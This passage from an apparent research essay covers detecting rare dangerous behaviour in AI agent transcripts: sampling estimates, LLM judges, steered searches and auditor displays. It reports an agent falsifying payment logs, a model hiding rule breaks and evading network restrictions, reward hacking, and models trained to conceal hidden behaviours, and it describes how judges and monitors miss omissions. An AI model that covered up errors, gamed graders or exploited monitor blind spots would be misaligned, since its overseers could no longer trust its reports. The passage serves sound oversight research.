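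where k is the total number of answers sampled. Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so half the time. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 would be harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. The same number of answers from the original model would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

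In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from brute-force sampling. It requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on single replies from fairly small models, not on agents. An estimate for a single request is also a poor guide to behaviour in use, because rephrasing the request could change the rate enormously. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated rate from about 1 in a million to 19%.

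Estimates for many requests together were more useful. Angell and colleagues took 25 rephrasings of each of 309 requests and estimated the rates for a random 30% of the requests. From these rates they could reliably predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request above a given rate.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst request in a large deployment from a much smaller test. A clean answer normally counts only as a pass, but they also measure how close each request came to failure. Their measure is the request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question.

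Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and sort the requests by score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should often rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The researchers therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

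Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 10 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one of those 10 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000.

| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 | −2.91 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | −2.22 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | −0.83 | Forecast |

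The score rises by 0.69 at each step. No request in the test would be likely to produce even one failure, but the forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 requests is about one in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. When the method used a test of 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

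Those results mostly concern the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the test and the deployment receive the same kinds of request. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test.

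A later test was less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

They show mathematically that this can happen when a kind of request is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, because the line then describes only the other requests. They built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the messages, so a test of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

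The refund case could easily have the same problem. A company could rerun each request many times and measure how often the agent pays the wrong account. But suppose the agent fails only when two accounts have similar names, as they do in 1 request in 5,000. A test of 200 requests would include no such request 96% of the time, and the company could not detect the failure from the scores on the other requests.

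Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst risk. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measures not used in training.

### Frequencies that developers report

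Some developers now publish rates for rare behaviours in their own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the misbehaviour in those replies, producing a forecast that could be compared with real use after release.

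For GPT-5.4, the comparison sample contained about 700,000 conversations. The measured rate of prohibited extremist content was 4.6 per 100,000 replies, or about 32 cases, which is enough for a rough estimate. The forecast had been 1.3 per 100,000. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 but the measured rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software closely enough.

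Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in the 700,000 conversations and found none. By the rule of three, a clean sample of this size would rule out rates above 0.0004%. They claim to rule out only rates above about 0.003%, because they assume that their search reliably notices a behaviour only if it appears at least ten times. They point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, as in stratified sampling.

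Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a behaviour much like the falsified log. Early versions of the model sometimes broke a rule and then tried to hide it, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, and no clear cover-ups by the final version. The passage does not give the number of transcripts behind these rates. Finding no cover-ups would rule out a rate of one in a million only if the monitoring covered about 3 million transcripts of the final version and could catch every cover-up.

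Other rates in the same document have a clearer basis. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and found that the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes. In 300,000 transcripts, that would be about 30 cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of similar size, in which that model speculated in about 0.1% of episodes about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose.

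The unit matters when comparing such figures. The Mythos Preview card reports some clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002% of completions (single responses from the model). If an agent's session contains 100 completions and each incident falls in a different session, that upper limit becomes 0.02% of sessions, the same as the rate of dangerous transcripts in the refund case.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely. The test missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later use. Anthropic says this was partly because the behaviours are rare, so finding them takes a large number of transcripts. It also says its automated tests could not easily imitate very long sessions. More transcripts of the same kind might therefore not have helped.

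## Finding the dangerous cases and putting them on the display

An auditor picking transcripts at random would need to read about half of the refund cluster to be fairly sure of finding one of its four dangerous transcripts. Searching for danger directly can take much less reading. A company can have a language model rank its existing transcripts by how harmful they look, or generate new conversations designed to bring out the harmful behaviour.

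### Ranking transcripts with an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that scores transcripts against a written criterion, such as "the agent sent money to the wrong account or recorded something that did not happen". Suppose a judge reads all 2,000 refund transcripts in full and flags 75% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest.

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 3 |
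| Harmless | 1,996 | about 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | about 23 |

About one in eight of the flagged transcripts is dangerous, compared with one in 500 in the whole cluster. The judge doesn't use the embedding, so it can do equally well in the isolated and look-alike versions if the transcript contains both the right account number and the one the agent used.

If the same judge screened all 20,000 transcripts and the other clusters contained nothing dangerous, it would flag about 203. That is as many as the auditor planned to read in total, and only 1 in 68 of the flagged transcripts would be dangerous.

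Both rates are invented, but 75% is close to what researchers have measured on a related task, finding errors planted in scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the three strongest AI reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the systems he tested caught between 30 and 71 of them. Newer models may do better.

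The 1% rate of false flags has less support. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and he did not check how many of the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

### When the judge misses the whole pattern

A catch rate is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose the company tests its judge on 100 dangerous transcripts. The judge catches all 75 in which the agent did something visibly wrong and none of the 25 in which the agent skipped a necessary step. Its catch rate is 75%, but it will probably miss skipped steps in new transcripts too.

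The four dangerous refunds show the same behaviour, so a judge that misses one will probably miss the others. Its chance of missing all four is therefore higher than the 0.4% it would be if the misses were independent. If it did miss all four, it would flag about 20 transcripts, all harmless. The auditor could not tell from the length of the list that the dangerous refunds were missing, because the number of false flags typically varies by four or five by chance alone.

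Using several judges helps if they have different weaknesses. Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, but running the same model three times found no additional ones. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper. In one case he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some measures might be unreported.

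Litvak considered correcting for missed errors by dividing the number found by the catch rate for that type of error. In the refund cluster, 3 divided by 0.75 gives 4, the correct number. But he points out that the correction fails for types that no system can catch. If the judge cannot detect false log entries, it finds none, and a company that still assumed a 75% catch rate would estimate that there are none.

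Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions in clinical notes that AI tools had drafted from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and counted how often an LLM judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the judges did so for 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, and for 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable.

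Listing the facts established in the consultation, then checking the note for each one, partly worked. Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes, while the second caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. At those rates, the first version would flag 55 transcripts in the refund cluster, about 1 of them dangerous, and the second would flag 125, of which 1.5 on average would be dangerous.

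Neither version could reliably find an omission when the missing fact appeared again elsewhere in the note. A falsified log could cause a similar problem, because a judge looking for any statement that the customer received the money will find one in the log. It is better to ask the judge narrow questions, such as which account the customer named, which account number the payment command contained, and whether the two match. These can reveal a wrong payment, but the company has to think of them first.

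### Generating new cases

A judge cannot find a behaviour that never appears in the existing transcripts, but the company can test for it by pushing the agent towards it in new conversations.

*Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024) presents an early method for finding harmful answers when an auditor can put the same question to a model 1,000 times. One of its six questions was "Can I fire an employee for being pregnant?", to which a "yes" could do serious damage. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Bell and Fonseca's software varied the temperature while recording how likely each answer would have been at the normal setting. This let them collect the mix of likely and unlikely answers they wanted.

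Bell and Fonseca tested the method on two small models. In 1,000 answers to each question, it found between 3 and 64 harmful ones, compared with 0 to 17 from ordinary sampling. For the question about pregnancy, it found 43 from each model, and ordinary sampling found none. Many harmful answers began with a few unlikely words, such as "Yes, you can", but were not especially improbable as a whole, because the rest followed naturally. Bell and Fonseca recommended that people, not models, judge the answers, because the harm can be subtle.

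In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) search whole conversations. They build on Bloom, a tool in which an AI auditor takes a short description of a behaviour, invents scenarios, plays the user in conversation with the tested model, and scores each transcript from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. WILT adds a way for the auditor to learn from the scores of earlier attempts and change its approach. It also shifts the tested model's choice of words towards what the model would say if told to show the behaviour, while excluding words that the unaltered model would hardly ever use.

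Skapars and Manino tried this search, called WILT, on four small models and eight behaviours. It produced higher scores than Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. On three behaviours, Bloom had made Qwen3.5-4B look more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B, but with WILT the two models looked equally unsafe.

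A company could describe the wrong payment to such a tool and have it invent customers, including some whose accounts have similar names. If the agent then paid the wrong account and falsified the log, the auditor would know this behaviour was possible and could look for the cause. But the method requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, and the tested model may detect that a scenario is artificial and behave differently. Skapars and Manino also note that the search leaves out any scenario the AI auditor cannot generate.

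### Why a search does not measure frequency

The 100% for Qwen3.5-4B is an average severity score for conversations that the software had steered towards encouraging self-harm. It does not mean that the model always encourages self-harm. Even the 51% came from keeping the best of several attempts at each scenario. With a single attempt, the average was 23.5%.

Skapars and Manino also counted how many ordinary replies it took to match the score of one steered reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour, with a median of 48.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap between ordinary and steered scores was similar for political bias (48 points) and self-harm (44 points), but matching one steered reply took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

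The number of cases a search finds is not enough to tell how often they normally occur. Suppose a search makes the refund agent pay the wrong account in half of its conversations. Out of 100 conversations, about 50 go wrong, whether the agent normally makes this mistake once in 5,000 conversations or once in 5 million. To estimate the normal rate, the company must know how much the search raised the probability of each case.

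With that information, it could correct the count by importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues do. The correction works only if the altered model can still produce every harmful answer that the original could. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's choice of words. WILT excludes unlikely words, so its search could never produce the harmful replies that contain one, and a corrected estimate would be too low. Even a perfect correction for the agent's replies would not account for how often real customers send messages like those the AI auditor invented.

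Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, write that automated searches for failures find extreme cases but lose "the probabilistic interpretation". Their method preserves that interpretation by searching in stages. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, and generates similar prompts for the next stage. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and 30% of the responses after two stages are severe enough to count, the estimated probability of such a response is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

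The method needed as few as 200 responses, but Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessively long and repetitive answers, not on dangerous actions. Their prompts were also strings of words generated from random numbers. They therefore treat the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

### People miss rare targets

A judge's list is useful only if the auditor recognises the dangerous transcripts in it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. WBUR (2011) gives an illustration from one of Wolfe's talks. If 20 of 40 bags contain weapons, a typical person checking the X-rays misses about four of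 the bags with weapons. If 20 of 1,000 bags do, the person misses eight or nine.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before saying they saw one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests the true average may be lower.

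Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find it even in novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

The effect may also depend on haste and attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people could catch many of their own mistakes if they were allowed to correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the misses among 60 people to wandering attention.

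An auditor faces the same combination of a rare target and a long series of harmless items as the participants in these studies, although none of them were reading transcripts. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed had targets in 2% to 5% of the low-prevalence images. Dangerous transcripts are rarer in the refund cluster, at 0.2%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found very poor detection of extremely rare items in millions of rounds of a smartphone game about airport security. The judge's list of 23 includes three dangerous transcripts, or 13%. If the auditor overlooked each of these with probability 0.3, independently of the others, they would still notice at least one 97% of the time.

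Rarity can also lead people to report too many cases. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. When people got feedback after every answer, they instead became too reluctant to report the rare category. Auditors seldom get such feedback, so an auditor who has read hundreds of harmless refunds might mistakenly treat a curt reply as dangerous, rather than overlook a false log entry.

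Remedies are limited. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. An auditor could similarly practise on a few known wrong payments before starting. Short lists and the freedom to revise earlier verdicts are easy to provide and may also help.

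### Labels that overstate the danger

A tool designed to find harm can make ordinary behaviour look harmful. Anthropic's August 2026 guidance gives two reasons why a cluster's label can sound worse than its typical member. The naming instructions include a slight preference for labels that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to describe harms. Legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats can be labelled "overconfidence".

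Requiring an answer for every conversation makes this worse. Anthropic imagines asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting still. Similarly, a judge that must name the agent's worst mistake in each refund transcript will report 2,000 mistakes, nearly all trivial. Letting it answer "nothing notable" should filter out most transcripts.

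Anthropic advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends classifiers with fixed categories for that, and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains. For the refund cluster, a label such as "agent misdirects refunds and falsifies records" would describe 4 transcripts correctly and 1,996 wrongly. The label "refund requests" would not reveal those four. Adding a count, as in "refund requests, with 3 confirmed wrong payments in 2,000 transcripts", avoids both errors.

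### A display in three parts

Auditors learn different things from typical, random and severe examples, so a display can show all three as long as it keeps them separate. The table shows what fills the five places for the refund cluster, using the isolated version and a judge that gives the dangerous transcripts its highest scores.

| Part | What the auditor sees | Note above the examples |
|---|---|---|
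| Typical | One ordinary refund | "A program picked this transcript because it is nearest the cluster's centre. It stands for the 1,836 transcripts (92%) that resemble it in topic and wording. The other 164 do not." |
| Random | Two transcripts, both ordinary refunds 84% of the time | "A program drew these two at random from all 2,000. Together they stand for the whole cluster, but two are too few to show how common anything is." |
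| Most severe | Two wrong payments with false log entries | "An AI judge flagged 23 of the 2,000 transcripts (1.2%), and a reviewer confirmed harm in 3 (0.15%). These two scored highest. They stand only for those 3 known cases, and there may be others." |

Each note also needs a link to the transcripts behind its numbers, so that the auditor can open the 164 unusual ones or the 23 that the judge flagged. The order of the examples matters too, because an auditor who sees the severe ones first might read the ordinary refund with suspicion, while a tired auditor might skim them if they come last without a clear heading.

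The reviewer's check keeps the third part from causing false alarms. The other 39 clusters hold 18,000 transcripts, and the judge would wrongly flag about 180 of them, or four to five per cluster. Without the check, nearly every cluster would show two harmless transcripts under the heading "most severe", and auditors would learn either to distrust the agent or to ignore the heading. If the reviewer confirms none of a cluster's flagged transcripts, the third part should show only a note of how many the judge flagged.

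The random part protects against a poor judge. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also did ordinary reviews. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary reviews therefore helped more than perfecting the flagging, though ordinary review is far less effective against a failure as rare as 1 in 500.

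Transcripts from a search such as BLOOM-WILT belong in a separate panel, because they come from outside the cluster and don't represent any share of it. Their note should state that a program steered the conversation, and should give a frequency only if someone has calculated the correction for that steering.

### What the display would still miss

How well the display works depends mostly on the judge. The table shows the chance that at least one of the five displayed transcripts is dangerous. The chances are calculated as if the two highest-scoring transcripts went onto the display without the reviewer's check, so they show the effect of the judge's ranking alone.

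| The judge | Isolated | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Catches three and ranks them highest | 100% | 100% |
| Catches three but ranks the 23 in random order | 25% | 25% |
| Misses all four | 0.4% | 0.6% |

In the middle row, a reviewer who read all 23 transcripts would find the three dangerous ones, and two of them would then reach the display. In the bottom row, the reviewer would find nothing and the third part would stay empty. In the isolated version, the display would then be much worse than farthest-first selection, which has an 18% chance. The auditor could still find all four dangerous transcripts by opening the 164 that are unlike the typical one. In the look-alike version, none of the dangerous transcripts would be in that group.

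Even with a good judge, the display leaves out the fourth dangerous transcript, and the count of 3 is only a minimum. The display also usually shows none of the 100 payment disputes, because the two random draws include one only 10% of the time. If disputes matter to the audit, they need their own cluster or a reserved place on the display.

Some failures would escape every part of the process. The transcript may lack the evidence, for example if the agent's software replaced the account number after the agent had entered the right one. The harm may also be a pattern across conversations, such as slightly slower refunds for customers with foreign names, even though each transcript looks acceptable. The company would have to compare groups of transcripts to find such a pattern.

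## Testing a display on auditors

The selection rule and the judge determine the chance that a dangerous transcript reaches the display. Only an experiment with auditors can show whether they notice it and what they conclude about the transcripts they have not read. Several research groups have studied how people judge data or models from selected examples, but most of these studies were small and used images or short texts.

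### Four people and six groups of photographs

Kim and colleagues, who developed MMD-critic, tested its prototypes and criticisms in a pilot study. Slides by Jitkrittum reproduce their account of it. Each question showed six groups of animal photographs, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked the participant to assign a new photograph to one of the groups. Four men each answered 21 questions, including three practice questions. The researchers varied how they represented each group.

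| What represented each group | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 points | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41 points | 1.04 |
| The same number of random images | 55% | 38 points | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 33 points | 1.86 |

Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Seeing every image helped no more than seeing a few random ones, and it took longest. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes.

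These differences are weak evidence because only four people took part. If the standard deviations describe the spread between participants, the 75% has a standard error of about 20 points, so the 12.5-point advantage from adding criticisms could easily be due to chance. The new photographs were also random members of their groups, so they were mostly ordinary, and a participant could do well while knowing nothing about the rare members.

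### Examples that fit together and still mislead

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to work out where an object-detection model fails. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 40 clusters of photographs on which the model often failed. For comparison, the researchers added 20 random sets of the model's errors. Each student looked at 20 images from each of 12 groups and wrote one hypothesis per group, for example that the model misses broccoli on pizza.

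That gave 180 hypotheses. To check them, Johnson and colleagues collected images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on its matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
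|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was reliably better than random errors. The students also marked which of the 20 images fitted their hypothesis, and the number that fitted was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms' clusters.

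Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms, because they look for errors, pick an unrepresentative sample of each kind of image. An algorithm could gather the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right. The same could happen with transcripts that an LLM judge flags as most severe. If the flagged transcripts all involve customers writing in Spanish, an auditor may conclude that the agent mishandles Spanish, even if it handles nearly all Spanish requests correctly. To check this, the auditor has to read Spanish transcripts that the judge did not flag. Johnson and colleagues likewise suggest tools that retrieve examples contradicting the user's hypothesis.

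Students also drew different conclusions from the same display. Three students saw each of the 40 clusters. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the clusters, and they wrote three different hypotheses for 30%. A company that shows a display to one auditor therefore learns little about what another would conclude.

Researchers had already met a similar problem when studying neurons in language models. To find out what a neuron represents, they often read the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT, an early language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

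Bolukbasi and colleagues then annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. Sets chosen with random combinations of neurons had patterns just as often as those for single neurons (82%), and each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average across four collections of text. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top-activating sentences is therefore not enough to show that the neuron has a clear meaning.

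This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at one extreme of any direction tend to resemble each other. Five transcripts near the centre of a cluster resemble one another for much the same reason. Their agreement results from how the program chose them, so an auditor should not count it as five separate pieces of evidence.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case in which the top-activating examples did not reveal a bias that a model was known to have learned, but examples from the middle of the activation range did. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a paper on explaining the features inside language models, still ranks each feature's examples by maximum activation and keeps up to 12. An audit display that ranks transcripts by a judge's score could include a few from the middle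 of the range to show auditors what the judge scores as borderline.

### Reading many outputs at once

A display could also help people read more. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024), 24 students read 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 and listed differences between the models. Each student did this twice, once with a plain list and once with a display that could arrange the answers in a grid and highlight similar sentences. With the grid and highlighting available, they listed more differences and worked longer (9.7 minutes against 8.8). In an easier task with only nine answers, the display had no measurable effect.

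Gero and colleagues also watched people use the display for their own work. One user, who was developing a prompt for journalistic feedback, hesitated to look at many answers at once. When she did, she noticed that her prompt had failed once in 50 attempts, a failure that would have broken the web application she planned. Dangerous transcripts in the refund cluster are a tenth as common, so 50 random transcripts would include one only 9.6% of the time.

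Gero and colleagues counted the differences that people listed but did not check whether they were real. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 50 crowdworkers could find a known systematic difference between two groups of ten short texts written by a language model. In one pair of groups, the difference was a doctor's gender, and fewer than 60% of people found it unaided. In the other pair, it was the crops on a farm, and only 25% found it, while 54% reported differences that were random variation. Showing people the words that distinguished the groups helped considerably, especially with the crops.

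People who work with AI systems have similar difficulties. In *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten practitioners reviewed horror stories and advertisements that a language model had written and an LLM judge had rated. One display showed an overall score and a justification for each text, and the other showed separate ratings for short fragments. With fragment ratings, the practitioners found more of the judge's errors (3.4 on average, against 2.3 with overall scores) but not more problems in the texts themselves (2.7 against 3.6, a difference that could be chance). With overall scores, most of them used the scores to decide which texts to open, often choosing those that scored 0% or 100%. An auditor who opened only those texts would miss a dangerous transcript with a middling score.

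In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) asked 16 researchers and practitioners to look for faulty explanations by models that answer questions about images. The participants identified more potential problems with a visual overview of the quality scores than with a spreadsheet-like display, though some preferred the simpler display for close reading. In earlier interviews, one practitioner said of current practice, "We usually sample examples, which is not very satisfactory."

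Noticing an error does not always change a person's verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of these errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But when the experts could revise their own ratings, they changed only 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

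As a rough guide, an auditor with the same catch rate who read the judge's list of 23 refund transcripts would notice at least one of the three dangerous ones 82% of the time, if the misses were independent. The auditor would also wrongly object to about two of the 20 harmless ones.

### How AI auditors respond to transcripts

Some auditors are AI models, and researchers can run many more experiments on them than on human auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario and plays it out with the model under test to try to bring out some behaviour. Other models then score the result from 1 to 10. In October 2026 the team reported what happened when the AI auditor could first read transcripts of the tested model working on a related benchmark. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, which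 here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task.

| AI auditor | Tested model | Without transcripts | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 9.1 |

The AI auditors apparently learned more from a description of what to look for than from examples of the tested model's behaviour. Along with the model's transcripts, they had received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. With a different description of reward hacking, the same transcripts had no clear effect. They also had no consistent effect for two other behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

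An experiment on displays should therefore include a group that reads a description of possible harms and sees no examples. Otherwise, if a severe example helps auditors, nobody will know whether the description alone would have helped as much.

In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor had to discover what was wrong with a model. The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. According to their announcement, the stronger of two methods reduced confessions to about 1% or 2% of test prompts.

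The AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model before making ten guesses about its behaviour. Another model compared the guesses with the known answer. With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts from 106 Petri audits of the same model, its success rate was slightly lower, at 30.9%.

The average combines large changes in both directions. With the transcripts, the AI auditor more often discovered that a model defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often that a model withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). When it read the summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas taken from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. In one case, the summaries plainly described a model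 growing more and more enthusiastic, but the AI auditor mistook this for sycophancy.

The most severe transcripts can therefore distract an AI auditor from problems it would otherwise have found. People might react the same way to the third part of the display proposed earlier, which shows the judge's two highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor who has just read about two wrong payments may spend the rest of the session looking for more.

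### Planting cases in a cluster

None of these experiments tested whether human auditors miss a rare and dangerous behaviour. Gero and colleagues leave auditing for harmful content to future work. Johnson and colleagues could check a hypothesis only if they found at least 15 matching images, so their method would have excluded a behaviour that appears in only four transcripts. The practitioners in the *EVALET* study were looking for common or significant problems, and the AI auditors in *AuditBench* were not choosing from a cluster of transcripts.

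Testing this requires a cluster whose contents the experimenters know. A company could start with refund transcripts that its staff have checked carefully and plant four dangerous ones among them. For the look-alike version, it could copy four ordinary refunds and change the account number in the payment command and the matching log entry. For the isolated version, it would also give the conversations unusual wording and steps. Someone who did not make the changes should then look for accidental clues, such as an out-of-order timestamp.

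Editing is simple, but an edited transcript may not resemble what a misbehaving agent would write. The *AuditBench* models avoid this problem because they produce the planted behaviour themselves. For example, one model praises Anthropic researchers, and experimenters could run it in 1,996 conversations with ordinary users and 4 with users who mention working at Anthropic. The behaviour is not dangerous, but it would be as rare as the wrong payments, and the experimenters would know where to find it.

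Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours trained into these models on purpose may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The models also keep the original model's quirks, so an auditor could report a real problem that is not the planted one. Scorers need a rule for such cases before the experiment begins.

### Separating what auditors see from what they notice

Comparing only the overall detection rates of two displays would not show why they differ. In the isolated version, farthest-first selection shows a dangerous transcript 18% of the time. Suppose auditors notice 70% of the dangerous transcripts they see, and 10% of those who see none find one by opening other transcripts. The overall detection rate would be 0.18 × 0.7 + 0.82 × 0.1, or about 21%. The 18% has already been calculated, so an experiment should measure the other two rates separately.

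To test whether auditors notice a dangerous transcript, every display would contain one. Some auditors would see it with four ordinary refunds, and others with one ordinary refund, one dispute and two harmless oddities. The isolated version stands out among ordinary refunds, but among oddities an auditor may take it for another harmless one. In the look-alike version, the oddities may draw attention away from an account number in a conversation that seems routine. Half of each group could see the two account numbers highlighted, to test whether highlighting helps more than changing the other examples.

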